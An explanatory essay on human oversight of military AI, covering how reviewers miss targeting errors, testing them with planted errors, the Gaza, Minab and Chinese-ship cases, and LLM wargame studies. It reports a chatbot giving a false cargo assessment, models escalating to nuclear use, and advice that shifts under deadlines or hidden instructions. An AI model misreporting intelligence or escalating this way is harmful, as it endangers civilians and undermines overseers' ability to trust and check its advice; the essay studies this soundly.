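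These experiments also tested how people respond to what is on the screen, but some of the worst errors may involve what is missing from it. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission. A January 2026 essay in War on the Rocks describes a "triage trap", in which fast software narrows the options before the commander realises there was a choice. In ordinary automation bias, the commander passes over a better target that is on the list, whereas in the triage trap that target may never be listed, so even a very sceptical reader of the list would not find it.

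Surveys of attitudes can't measure how often people catch a wrong recommendation, because an officer can have sensible views about trusting AI and still miss an error. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at US war colleges about hypothetical systems to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions.

### What helps people notice errors

The West Point results suggest that training may help people catch a machine's mistakes. But Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge may make people readier to accept a machine's advice, so a short course might increase operators' trust without making them better at finding mistakes. The US Army could check this by testing Maven operators on a set of known errors before and after its eight-hour course.

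Information about an adviser's reliability has affected some groups more than others. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made little difference to the young people in the comparison group or, in the full nine-country sample, to people with below-average trust in AI.

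These descriptions covered the adviser as a whole. Neither aircraft experiment tested a system that displays its confidence in each case, such as 90 percent that one truck is a launcher and 60 percent that the next one is. These figures should help if about nine in ten of the trucks marked "90 percent" really are launchers. But if the system relies on an outdated record, it may display high confidence in the cases that people most need to doubt.

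The evidence on explanations conflicts. In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information closed the gap in approval between software and human officers. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), it also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of recommendations. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review, warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In their reading, the best designs get people to think critically about the advice and verify it independently.

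Both findings could be true. If an explanation gives the date of the evacuation report, a reviewer knows what to check. But reviewers will approve good and bad plans alike if the explanation only makes the plan sound reasonable. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to attach convincing explanations to wrong recommendations and count how many people still objected.

It makes sense for reviewers to write down their own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, because they will then notice when the two differ and have a position to defend. But in both aircraft experiments everyone answered first, so the results can't show whether this helps. They may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice, because headquarters staff normally see the recommendation before they have formed a view. If an analyst has to assess every target from scratch, the software saves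 little time, so commanders might reserve the practice for a random sample or for the most dangerous strikes.

### A thousand recommendations a day

All of these remedies take time. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 recommendations a day and spends 20 minutes checking each one. That takes 333 person-hours a day, or about 42 reviewers in eight-hour shifts, with 14 on duty at any time. At 20 seconds each, one person could check them all in under six hours. These figures are hypothetical, although some reports from Gaza have given a review time of 20 seconds, which others dispute.

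A reviewer can open the source images, check their dates and telephone someone in 20 minutes, but can only read the summary and perhaps glance at a picture in 20 seconds. Reviewers could compromise by spending 20 minutes on each of the 100 most doubtful cases and 20 seconds on each of the other 900, which would take about 38 hours, or five people's shifts. But if the software picks the 100 cases by its own confidence scores, errors with high scores will get only 20 seconds of review each.

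Reviewers can get bored even when staffing is generous. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who checks 24 per shift will encounter a wrong one about once every two shifts. In between, the reviewer sees only correct recommendations, and Lyell and Coiera found the most automation bias under that condition.

Reviewers may also have a reason to go along with the machine. Dobos and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less responsible for a bad outcome because they share the decision with a machine. An officer who rejects a recommended target that turns out to be a real missile launcher bears the responsibility alone. Procedures can add to the pressure. Kahn and colleagues point out that if orders tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers responsible are at fault, regardless of the reviewer's psychology. A command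 that assigns one reviewer to 1,000 recommendations is making much the same decision to over-trust the algorithm, even if no written order says so.

### Why approval rates mislead

A reviewer's approval rate reveals very little about whether they are paying attention. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 98 percent of its recommendations, only 2 percentage points fewer than someone who approves them all without checking. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each see the same 1,000 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

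| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Sound recommendations rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98% |
| Rubber stamp | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 100% |
| Rejects 20 at random | 0.4 of 20, on average | 19.6 of 980, on average | 98% |
| Suspicious but fallible | 15 of 20 | 85 of 980 | 90% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who rejects at random have the same approval rate. The suspicious reviewer has the lowest approval rate and might look obstructive to a commander in a hurry, but catches three-quarters of the errors. If a headquarters set a target for rejections, staff could meet it without opening any images.

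A commander needs the two middle columns to tell these reviewers apart, and filling in those columns requires knowing which recommendations were wrong. In real operations nobody knows this at the time, and often nobody finds out later.

### Planting known errors

The remedy is to give reviewers some recommendations that the organisers know to be wrong. They take realistic cases, spoil some of them, mix these with sound ones, and record what the reviewers do with both. Suppose that the reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75 percent. With so few cases the true rate could be rather different. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a range:

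**( p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )**

Here *p* is the share caught (0.75), *n* is the number of planted errors (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval, which runs from about 63 to 84 percent. At those rates, a headquarters that receives 20 wrong recommendations a day would miss about three to seven of them. Planting 240 errors, with the same share caught, would narrow the range to about 69 to 80 percent.

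The formula assumes that the 60 results are independent. If five reviewers each see 12 errors, or if half of the errors are versions of the same outdated map, the real uncertainty is larger. The organisers also have to count how many sound recommendations the reviewers reject, because someone who rejects everything will catch all 60 errors.

The errors also need to be plausible, because an obvious one, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, would test very little. A useful set would include a current image attached to an old record, a count of civilians taken from the wrong village, and a list of options that leaves out the best one. The last would test for the errors of omission that the aircraft experiments could not measure.

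It is harder to make errors as rare in an exercise as they are in real use. If only 2 percent of cases are wrong, as in the example, reviewers have to work through 3,000 cases to meet 60 errors, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes per case. If 10 percent are wrong, it takes 200 hours, but reviewers will soon learn to expect errors. An exercise could use the higher rate for most sessions and the lower rate for a few long ones, to measure how far detection falls when errors are rare.

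The main objection to planted errors, that they would disturb live operations, is a good one. A false target could spread to other databases or draw a drone away from a real one, and if the reviewer missed it, somebody might bomb it. Staff who knew that some warnings were fake might also hesitate over a real one. Airport security services plant fake weapons in X-ray images of real luggage, but a screener who misses one does no harm, because the bag contains no such weapon.

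Planted errors therefore belong in exercises, on a copy of the system with no connection to weapons or live databases. The reviewers should be the people who do the job, with their usual screens, workload and hours. They will still know it is an exercise and will probably be more careful than usual, so their score is likely to overstate how well they would do in war.

A score also goes out of date when the software changes. If an update changes the kinds of mistake a system makes, reviewers who were good at catching the old ones may have to learn to catch the new ones. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody can judge how far operators should rely on a system without a defined baseline for its performance. They list supervisability among the assumptions behind established testing but do not assess it.

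## What did human checks catch and miss in recent wars?

In war, nobody labels an AI system's wrong recommendations in advance, and outsiders usually learn of them from leaks, survivors or official inquiries. Since 2023, three cases have become public in enough detail to compare. Israeli officers in Gaza reportedly took seconds to approve targeting people whom software had marked as militants. American reviewers accepted an Iranian school as a military base. US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misread its cargo, and stopped only when officials looked at the intelligence again. Much about all three cases is still secret, so it matters who made each claim.

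### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has reportedly used two systems to nominate targets in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or related armed groups, and Gospel marks buildings that may be Hamas assets. In *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion from mid-2026, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment said Israel had reason to want such software because it was collecting something like a million phone calls a day, more than any staff could sift by hand.

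Under the checking procedure described in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*, analysts decided whether an output qualified as a target, and a more senior intelligence officer could then confirm the strike.

Most of what the public knows about these checks in practice comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, in April 2024. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of the time. Even so, according to Keating's (2026) summary of the reporting in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for its decisions. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was whether the person was a man, because the officers assumed that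 Hamas's armed wing had no women.

That check could catch a mistake only when the person marked was a woman. The officers also said Lavender marked civilians who had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one, and any men among them would pass the check. If the 10 percent figure held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

The Israeli military denied this account when it appeared. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definition. The two sides may partly be describing the same software differently, since a database that combines sources can also suggest who belongs to Hamas. Both accounts of the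 review could also be true if the directives required an examination that officers under pressure did not carry out.

The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how often that happened, and there is no public count of how many of Lavender's suggestions analysts rejected. The 10 percent figure is hard to interpret without the sample behind it. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel as Feldstein, pointed out that people disagree about whether an army should target only senior Hamas officials or also people who run errands for the group. If an army counts errand-runners as members, its measured error rate falls even though the software is no better.

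### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Counts of the dead differ. In March, Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168, citing UN and Iranian officials, while Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175. A UN fact-finding mission later put the toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), the fullest account of what went wrong, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

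That account comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters spoke to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. US records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Much of the work of preparing target lists used to take hours, and Maven cut that to several minutes.

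None of this shows that AI caused the strike, or even that it first proposed the school as a target. Former officers and others interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed the people who gather and update intelligence. They thought the site was a "deliberate" target, meaning one that staff select in advance, and that it probably came from a list the United States had compiled over decades. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) notes that officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

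Many people had a chance to question the record. A target normally goes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, and Albergotti's sources said that reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Target vetting, a separate check of the underlying intelligence, is optional. It is unclear whether anyone requested it before the strike, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

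Civilian-harm specialists could have provided another check. They map where civilians are and look for less dangerous ways to strike. After cuts by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, Central Command had one specialist instead of ten, and the command did not involve the team in planning. No specialist reviewed the site, though a review might not have exposed the mistake.

Satellite images that anyone can buy show that builders had separated the school from the base by 2017, with walls and its own entrances. By 2018 the school had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late, The Decoder reports. The analyst's check had caught the changes more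 than six years before the strike, but the planners never received the information.

Confidence in the military label stayed high as the target moved from one group of reviewers to the next, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Each new approval probably made the label seem more reliable, even though the reviewers relied on the same record. Albergotti's sources described software that could compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel, but staff normally used it after a person had noticed something odd. Nobody in the final reviews is known to have noticed anything odd.

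Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. This is close to the case that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagined, in which commanders overrate the software and its makers regard its use as someone else's responsibility.

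The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and the officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had still not published it as of 23 October. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise-missile base, according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*. The UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. These findings do not establish how much Maven contributed to the error.

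### Changes to Maven after the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to a 22 September Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now review the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. Central Command has added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

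The open sources may be the most useful of these changes. If a military record consistently describes a naval base, software has nothing to flag until it compares the record with a map or business directory that shows a school at the same address. Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases. An analyst has to act on the warning and get the correction into the right database, which is where the process failed in 2019.

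A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. But as with human reviewers, it is hard to judge how well they work without also counting misses and false alarms. The new functions could also increase automation bias, because staff who expected too much of Maven before the strike now have better reasons to rely on it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could lead to another such strike.

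### The Chinese cargo ship

Someone caught the error about the Chinese ship in time. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, first reported the case for CNN on 18 September, citing four unnamed sources. In the spring, during the war with Iran, a special operations analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and falsely concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

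The analyst should have checked the claim first, and then the people who received the report should have checked it. CNN's sources said the armed forces have no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in target identification and selection, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Opportunities for such mistakes are growing. More than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*.

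Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who didn't question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what it is based on. The standard format probably added to the problem here, because officers who might have doubted a chatbot's answer received what looked like any other report.

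Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an AI chatbot had produced its contents and misidentified the cargo, so they called off the operation. TechRadar reports that officials looked at the underlying information only shortly before the planned boarding.

The reason they looked is not public. They may have looked because it was a routine step, because one officer was sceptical, or because boarding a Chinese ship was obviously dangerous. If the danger was the reason, a similar mistake about a truck in the desert might well have been missed.

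CNN did not specify what the ship was carrying or where it was going, and Central Command did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Two weeks after CNN's report, Keating wrote that it was still unknown exactly how the analyst had used AI and how the error came to light. One source said that the flawed intelligence report "almost started a war", but this is a guess about how Beijing would have responded.

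### Where the errors came from

| | Gaza, as +972's sources described it | Minab | Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Phones and names that pointed to the wrong person | An outdated record, the main known fault | No known fault |
| Inference | Software judged who belonged to Hamas | No known fault | A false conclusion about the cargo, the main known fault |
| Presentation | Little public information | A military label that nobody removed | A standard format that hid the chatbot's part |
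| Pace | About 20 seconds for a target | Over 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | Forces moved before officials examined the sources |
| Successful check | None on public record | An analyst's note in 2019, which planners never saw | A closer examination, just before the boarding |
| Did that check use information the system had not supplied? | Not applicable | Yes, signs of change that the targeting record lacked | Unclear; perhaps only the material the chatbot had used |

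A check that would catch one of these errors might miss another. At Minab, the targeting record described a military base, and reviewers could not have found the error by rereading it. They needed a newer photograph, the analyst's note or a map. In the case of the ship, the chatbot seems to have drawn a false conclusion from usable sources. An officer could find that mistake without new information by reading the sources instead of relying on the formatted report. A reviewer who has only the system's conclusion cannot make either check.

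Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, told the Council on Foreign Relations meeting that a senior commander usually decides whether to hit the targets that staff nominate. For "dynamic" targets, which appear during the fighting, the whole process may take only a few minutes. He said rubber-stamping becomes a concern if superiors keep demanding more targets. +972's sources described this happening in Gaza.

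But the building in Minab was a fixed target, and its new walls had been visible for about nine years. The rush in late February removed the last chances to find an error that the armed forces had already had plenty of time to correct. More time on the final day would have helped only if someone had used it to check a source other than the record.

### Why these cases don't give an error rate

These cases became public because many people died or because someone talked to a reporter. An error that an analyst corrects rarely makes the news, and a wrong strike that leaves no witnesses may not either. One well-documented strike on a school is consistent with an error rate of 0.1 percent, which would be 13 of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, and also with a rate of 5 percent, which would be 650.

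It can be hard even to tell whose strike caused the harm. Cooper told senators he believed munitions from partner forces caused at least a dozen of the reported incidents, according to Missy Ryan of *The Atlantic*, who chaired the Council on Foreign Relations meeting.

A random sample of strikes would be much more informative than a collection of scandals. If investigators with full access examined 300 strikes chosen at random and found no wrong targets, they could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrong targets was below about 1 percent. To learn whether AI had raised or lowered that rate, they would also need a similar sample of strikes that staff had planned without it. Human analysts make deadly mistakes on their own, such as the misidentification that led to the 2021 Kabul strike, which killed 10 civilians.

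### Could AI-assisted targeting reduce harm to civilians?

People who favour AI in targeting can cite Minab as evidence. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because it can take in far more information than a human-led system. A closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the disaster. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person.

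AI may also help reduce harm to civilians. Margulies (2023), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites a report by the research organisation CNA, which suggests that AI could help planners learn more about civilians' "patterns of life", such as when a market is busy. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, a nonprofit that wants armed forces to kill fewer civilians, says AI could help them do so. The Israeli army argues that its systems make strikes more precise, but the Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* disputes this.

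This case is plausible, but it rests on what the software could do, and the limited evidence on what it has done is less encouraging. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed Maven identifying objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The software has changed a great deal since then, and recognising objects is only part of what Maven does.

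*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased, and it found no evidence that the algorithms had reduced it. The investigation can't show that Maven caused the increase, because the US government has not disclosed which strikes used it, and the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year.

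Shabibi also describes a case in which better detection may have led to civilian deaths. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a helicopter attack that might not have happened otherwise. A survivor, who lost his right arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it.

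Even if software makes each strike safer, total harm also depends on how many strikes there are:

**Civilian harm = number of strikes × average harm per strike**

If a force halves the average harm per target but strikes three times as many targets, total harm rises by 50 percent, even if every target is lawful. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) similarly distinguishes the effect of decision-support systems on people's judgement from their effect on the scale and speed of targeting. Abraham mainly criticises the scale of Israel's campaign. In his view, AI let the army achieve the results of carpet bombing while keeping the legitimacy of an attack based on data.

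A force with a fixed list of targets could use the same software to spend longer examining each one, which might spare many people. But Feldstein told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that commanders deploy these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He said that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war.

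## Why are strategic decisions harder to check than targeting decisions?

Feldstein complains that targeting systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war. That question belongs to strategic control, which means deciding whether to use force, for what aim and within what limits, how far to escalate, and when to stop. A targeting cell can be right about every building it strikes even if the war should have ended a month earlier.

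Political leaders and their most senior commanders make strategic decisions, and AI is beginning to play a role in these too. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that developers are already working on language-model tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and compare courses of action.

### Nobody sees the other outcome

Suppose a president receives an AI system's assessment, with 80 percent confidence, that a neighbour's troop movements mean an attack within three days. If she strikes first, the war that follows can't show whether the neighbour would have attacked. If she waits and no attack comes, the assessment may have been wrong, or the neighbour may have called off the attack because her forces went on alert.

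*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) contrasts strategic decisions with the use of codes. A navy knows what it wants from a code, and the code has clearly failed if the enemy reads a message and acts on it. Leaders who want "the right advice" about going to war have no such test of whether they received it.

Strategic decisions are also harder to check because they are rarer. A war involves thousands of targeting decisions but only one decision to start it, and the enemy is usually new. Developers therefore have little data for training or testing, and data from one war may not apply to the next.

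Planted errors are also less useful for testing how well people check strategic decisions. The organisers of an exercise can label a school as a barracks and count how many reviewers notice, because they know what the building is. They can't use a recommendation to blockade a port as a planted error if experts disagree about whether a blockade would be a mistake.

Strategic decisions are also harder to check because the adversary reacts to them. An analyst's belief about whether a building is a school doesn't change what the building is. But if a government mobilises in response to a false warning of war, its rival may mobilise too, and the warning can then come true.

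Some parts of strategic advice can still be checked. The president's staff can use another source to confirm how many divisions are at the border. If the system makes many short-term forecasts, someone can track how often they come true. But nobody can settle whether a disputed province is worth a war from a track record, and a finished recommendation combines facts, forecasts and value judgments in one paragraph.

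### Wargames with language models

Because real wars provide so few cases, researchers have tested language models in invented ones. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, with ten runs of each starting scenario. In each run, a single model played eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

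Escalation scores rose at first for every model, and no model de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the two weeks. Even when the game began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 used them in about 0.2 percent of its actions in that scenario, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7 percent.

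*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human experts in a two-move game about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion among the players or only a list of actions. The models also did not reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences.

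These models are now several generations old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used the newer GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention, which could be a bluff, and then simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an "accident" that made them more severe, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

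In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Models reached all-out nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

GPT-5.2's behaviour depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of its games against them. A tester who ran only the games without a deadline would have concluded that it was cautious.

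Payne's rules explain some of the escalation. The side that chooses the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. Both sides lose forces in nuclear combat, but Payne still counts a winner in every game, including those that reached all-out war. Escalation was therefore a reasonable strategy for a model that detected the link between escalation and territory in earlier turns.

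*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a newer study by researchers at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, asked models separate questions instead of playing out a crisis. It used 151 scenarios with real countries in the decision-maker's role. Eight models answered every version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of its answers.

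The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model's five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice.

### What simulated crises can show

The 95 percent figure is the share of games, each with many turns, in which either side made at least one nuclear strike, while the figure of under 2 percent is a share of individual answers. The models and rules also differed. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use to a real president.

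These experiments can show that advice is unstable, which is a problem even if nobody knows the right answer. They can also show what changes the advice, such as a deadline or the name of the country. Jensen and colleagues found that the average rate of nuclear threats and use was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States. They don't call this bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies and some of the difference may be appropriate.

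Consistent advice can still be bad, though. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, and it also chose nuclear use most often. The researchers had no answers from human experts, so they couldn't tell whether people would have been more consistent or more restrained. They also didn't test whether leaders would follow the advice. A real system would have its own instructions, documents and tools, so it might behave quite differently from the underlying model.

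Elbaum and Panter showed how much such instructions can matter. They reran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test, a short instruction to think about de-escalation cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear actions.

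They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that some of the early alarm was about models that researchers had given little guidance. But they acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the countries achieved any aim other than controlling escalation. A model that always advised giving in would look excellent by that measure. If a sentence or two can halve escalation, a different sentence could presumably increase it, and the president wouldn't see either one.

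### The people between the developer and the leader

The person who writes that sentence is probably what Müller and colleagues call an *integrator*, someone who fits an AI system into an existing organisation. Integrators explain the leaders' needs to the developers, and help the leaders question the system and interpret its answers. The paper builds on work by Erskine and Miller, who in 2024 identified four "complications" of using AI in decisions to resort to force. One is that AI changes how organisations make decisions.

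Integrators can change the advice without anyone intending to mislead the leader. In 2003, users of a US military planning system kept asking for one simple way to enter their plans, and avoided the more flexible but complicated method. An integrator who grants such a request makes the system easier to use, but may leave no room in it for some caveats. If the advice turns out badly, people tend to blame the developers for a design fault or the users for an error, and overlook the integrator.

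The integrator's choices are also hard to test. Companies often try two versions of a screen on thousands of customers, but a system for deciding on war has only a handful of users, who may leave after the next election. These users are also powerful enough to overrule an integrator who raises a concern, or to dismiss one who works on contract.

Leaders have always depended on aides who decide what goes into a briefing. A president can ask an aide what he left out, and another department may have written its own briefing. But when software helps write briefings, an instruction inside it affects all of them, possibly across several departments, and nobody in the room may know the instruction exists.

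Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory training for integrators, structured discussions with users, and thorough documentation. They argue from organisational theory and older technologies such as aircraft carriers, so the weakness they identify is plausible, but they have not shown that it has already distorted a decision about war.

### Could AI slow a rush to war?

AI might also improve these decisions. Elbaum and Panter point out that models can take in more data than people can, run many more wargames, and suggest ideas without human emotion. In their example, an officer at US European Command gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The same officer could ask for five ways to back down without losing face, options that an ambitious aide might hesitate to propose.

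A little evidence suggests that models can widen the options. When Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "none of the above" as an extra choice, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which wasn't on the original list. Across all the topics, however, most of the alternatives closely resembled a listed option. Payne's models never used any of the eight concession options they were given. Leaders who want a wider choice will probably have to ask for it explicitly.

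The effect on speed also depends on the adversary. Software that does a week's analysis in an hour gives a government the rest of the week to think only if the adversary doesn't force an earlier decision. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, argues that armed forces can gain an advantage by using AI to limit an adversary's choices and "compress opportunities for political intervention". Annett would keep a human in the loop where escalation is at stake, but if two rivals both follow this strategy, each will leave the other less time to find a way out. Elbaum and Panter themselves warn that speed and a lack of emotion may be weaknesses in a crisis, when leaders may need to understand an opponent's fears or give tempers time to cool.

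### Nuclear weapons: who decides, and who warns

Governments have set a limit on AI's role in the most dangerous strategic decision. In November 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment, with no inspections to verify it. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a step, call it valuable but only a beginning. According to Jensen and colleagues, all nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have now said in some form that humans will control decisions to use these weapons.

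US law also focuses on the decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use them. Some lawmakers want firmer rules. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* describes a bill Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 that would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI to authorise a nuclear launch. A June bill from Senator Adam Schiff would write into law the Pentagon's existing policy against removing humans from decisions on nuclear use.

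None of these measures sets a standard for the software that detects a launch, judges whether it is real, or estimates what the enemy intends. A president who personally orders a nuclear strike because of a false warning would comply with all of them.

Scharre and Depp say that nuclear operations are a low priority for AI at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on areas such as planning and intelligence analysis. But ordinary intelligence can also start a crisis between nuclear powers, as the false report about the Chinese cargo ship might have done.

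In the best-known case of a person stopping a false nuclear warning, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre in September 1983 when the satellite warning system appeared to detect five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and did not report an attack. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed a launch.

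Petrov was right, but he later said that he was far from certain. Another officer might have reported an attack, so the case doesn't show that people can be relied on to catch false alarms. Petrov had a chance of catching this one because the radar reports and his own knowledge of strategy did not come from the satellites. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* argues more generally that human oversight is plausible when people have independent information, but may be an illusion when they rely on the same inputs as the machine.

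Suppose an AI system now combines the satellite and radar data and reports to the officer on duty, with 94 percent confidence, that an attack is under way. If it gives proper weight to the lack of radar contact, it might identify a false alarm faster than Petrov did. If it doesn't, the officer may never learn that the radar and the satellites disagree. For the officer to see that disagreement, designers would have to show the radar data separately, and commanders would have to give the officer time to look at it.

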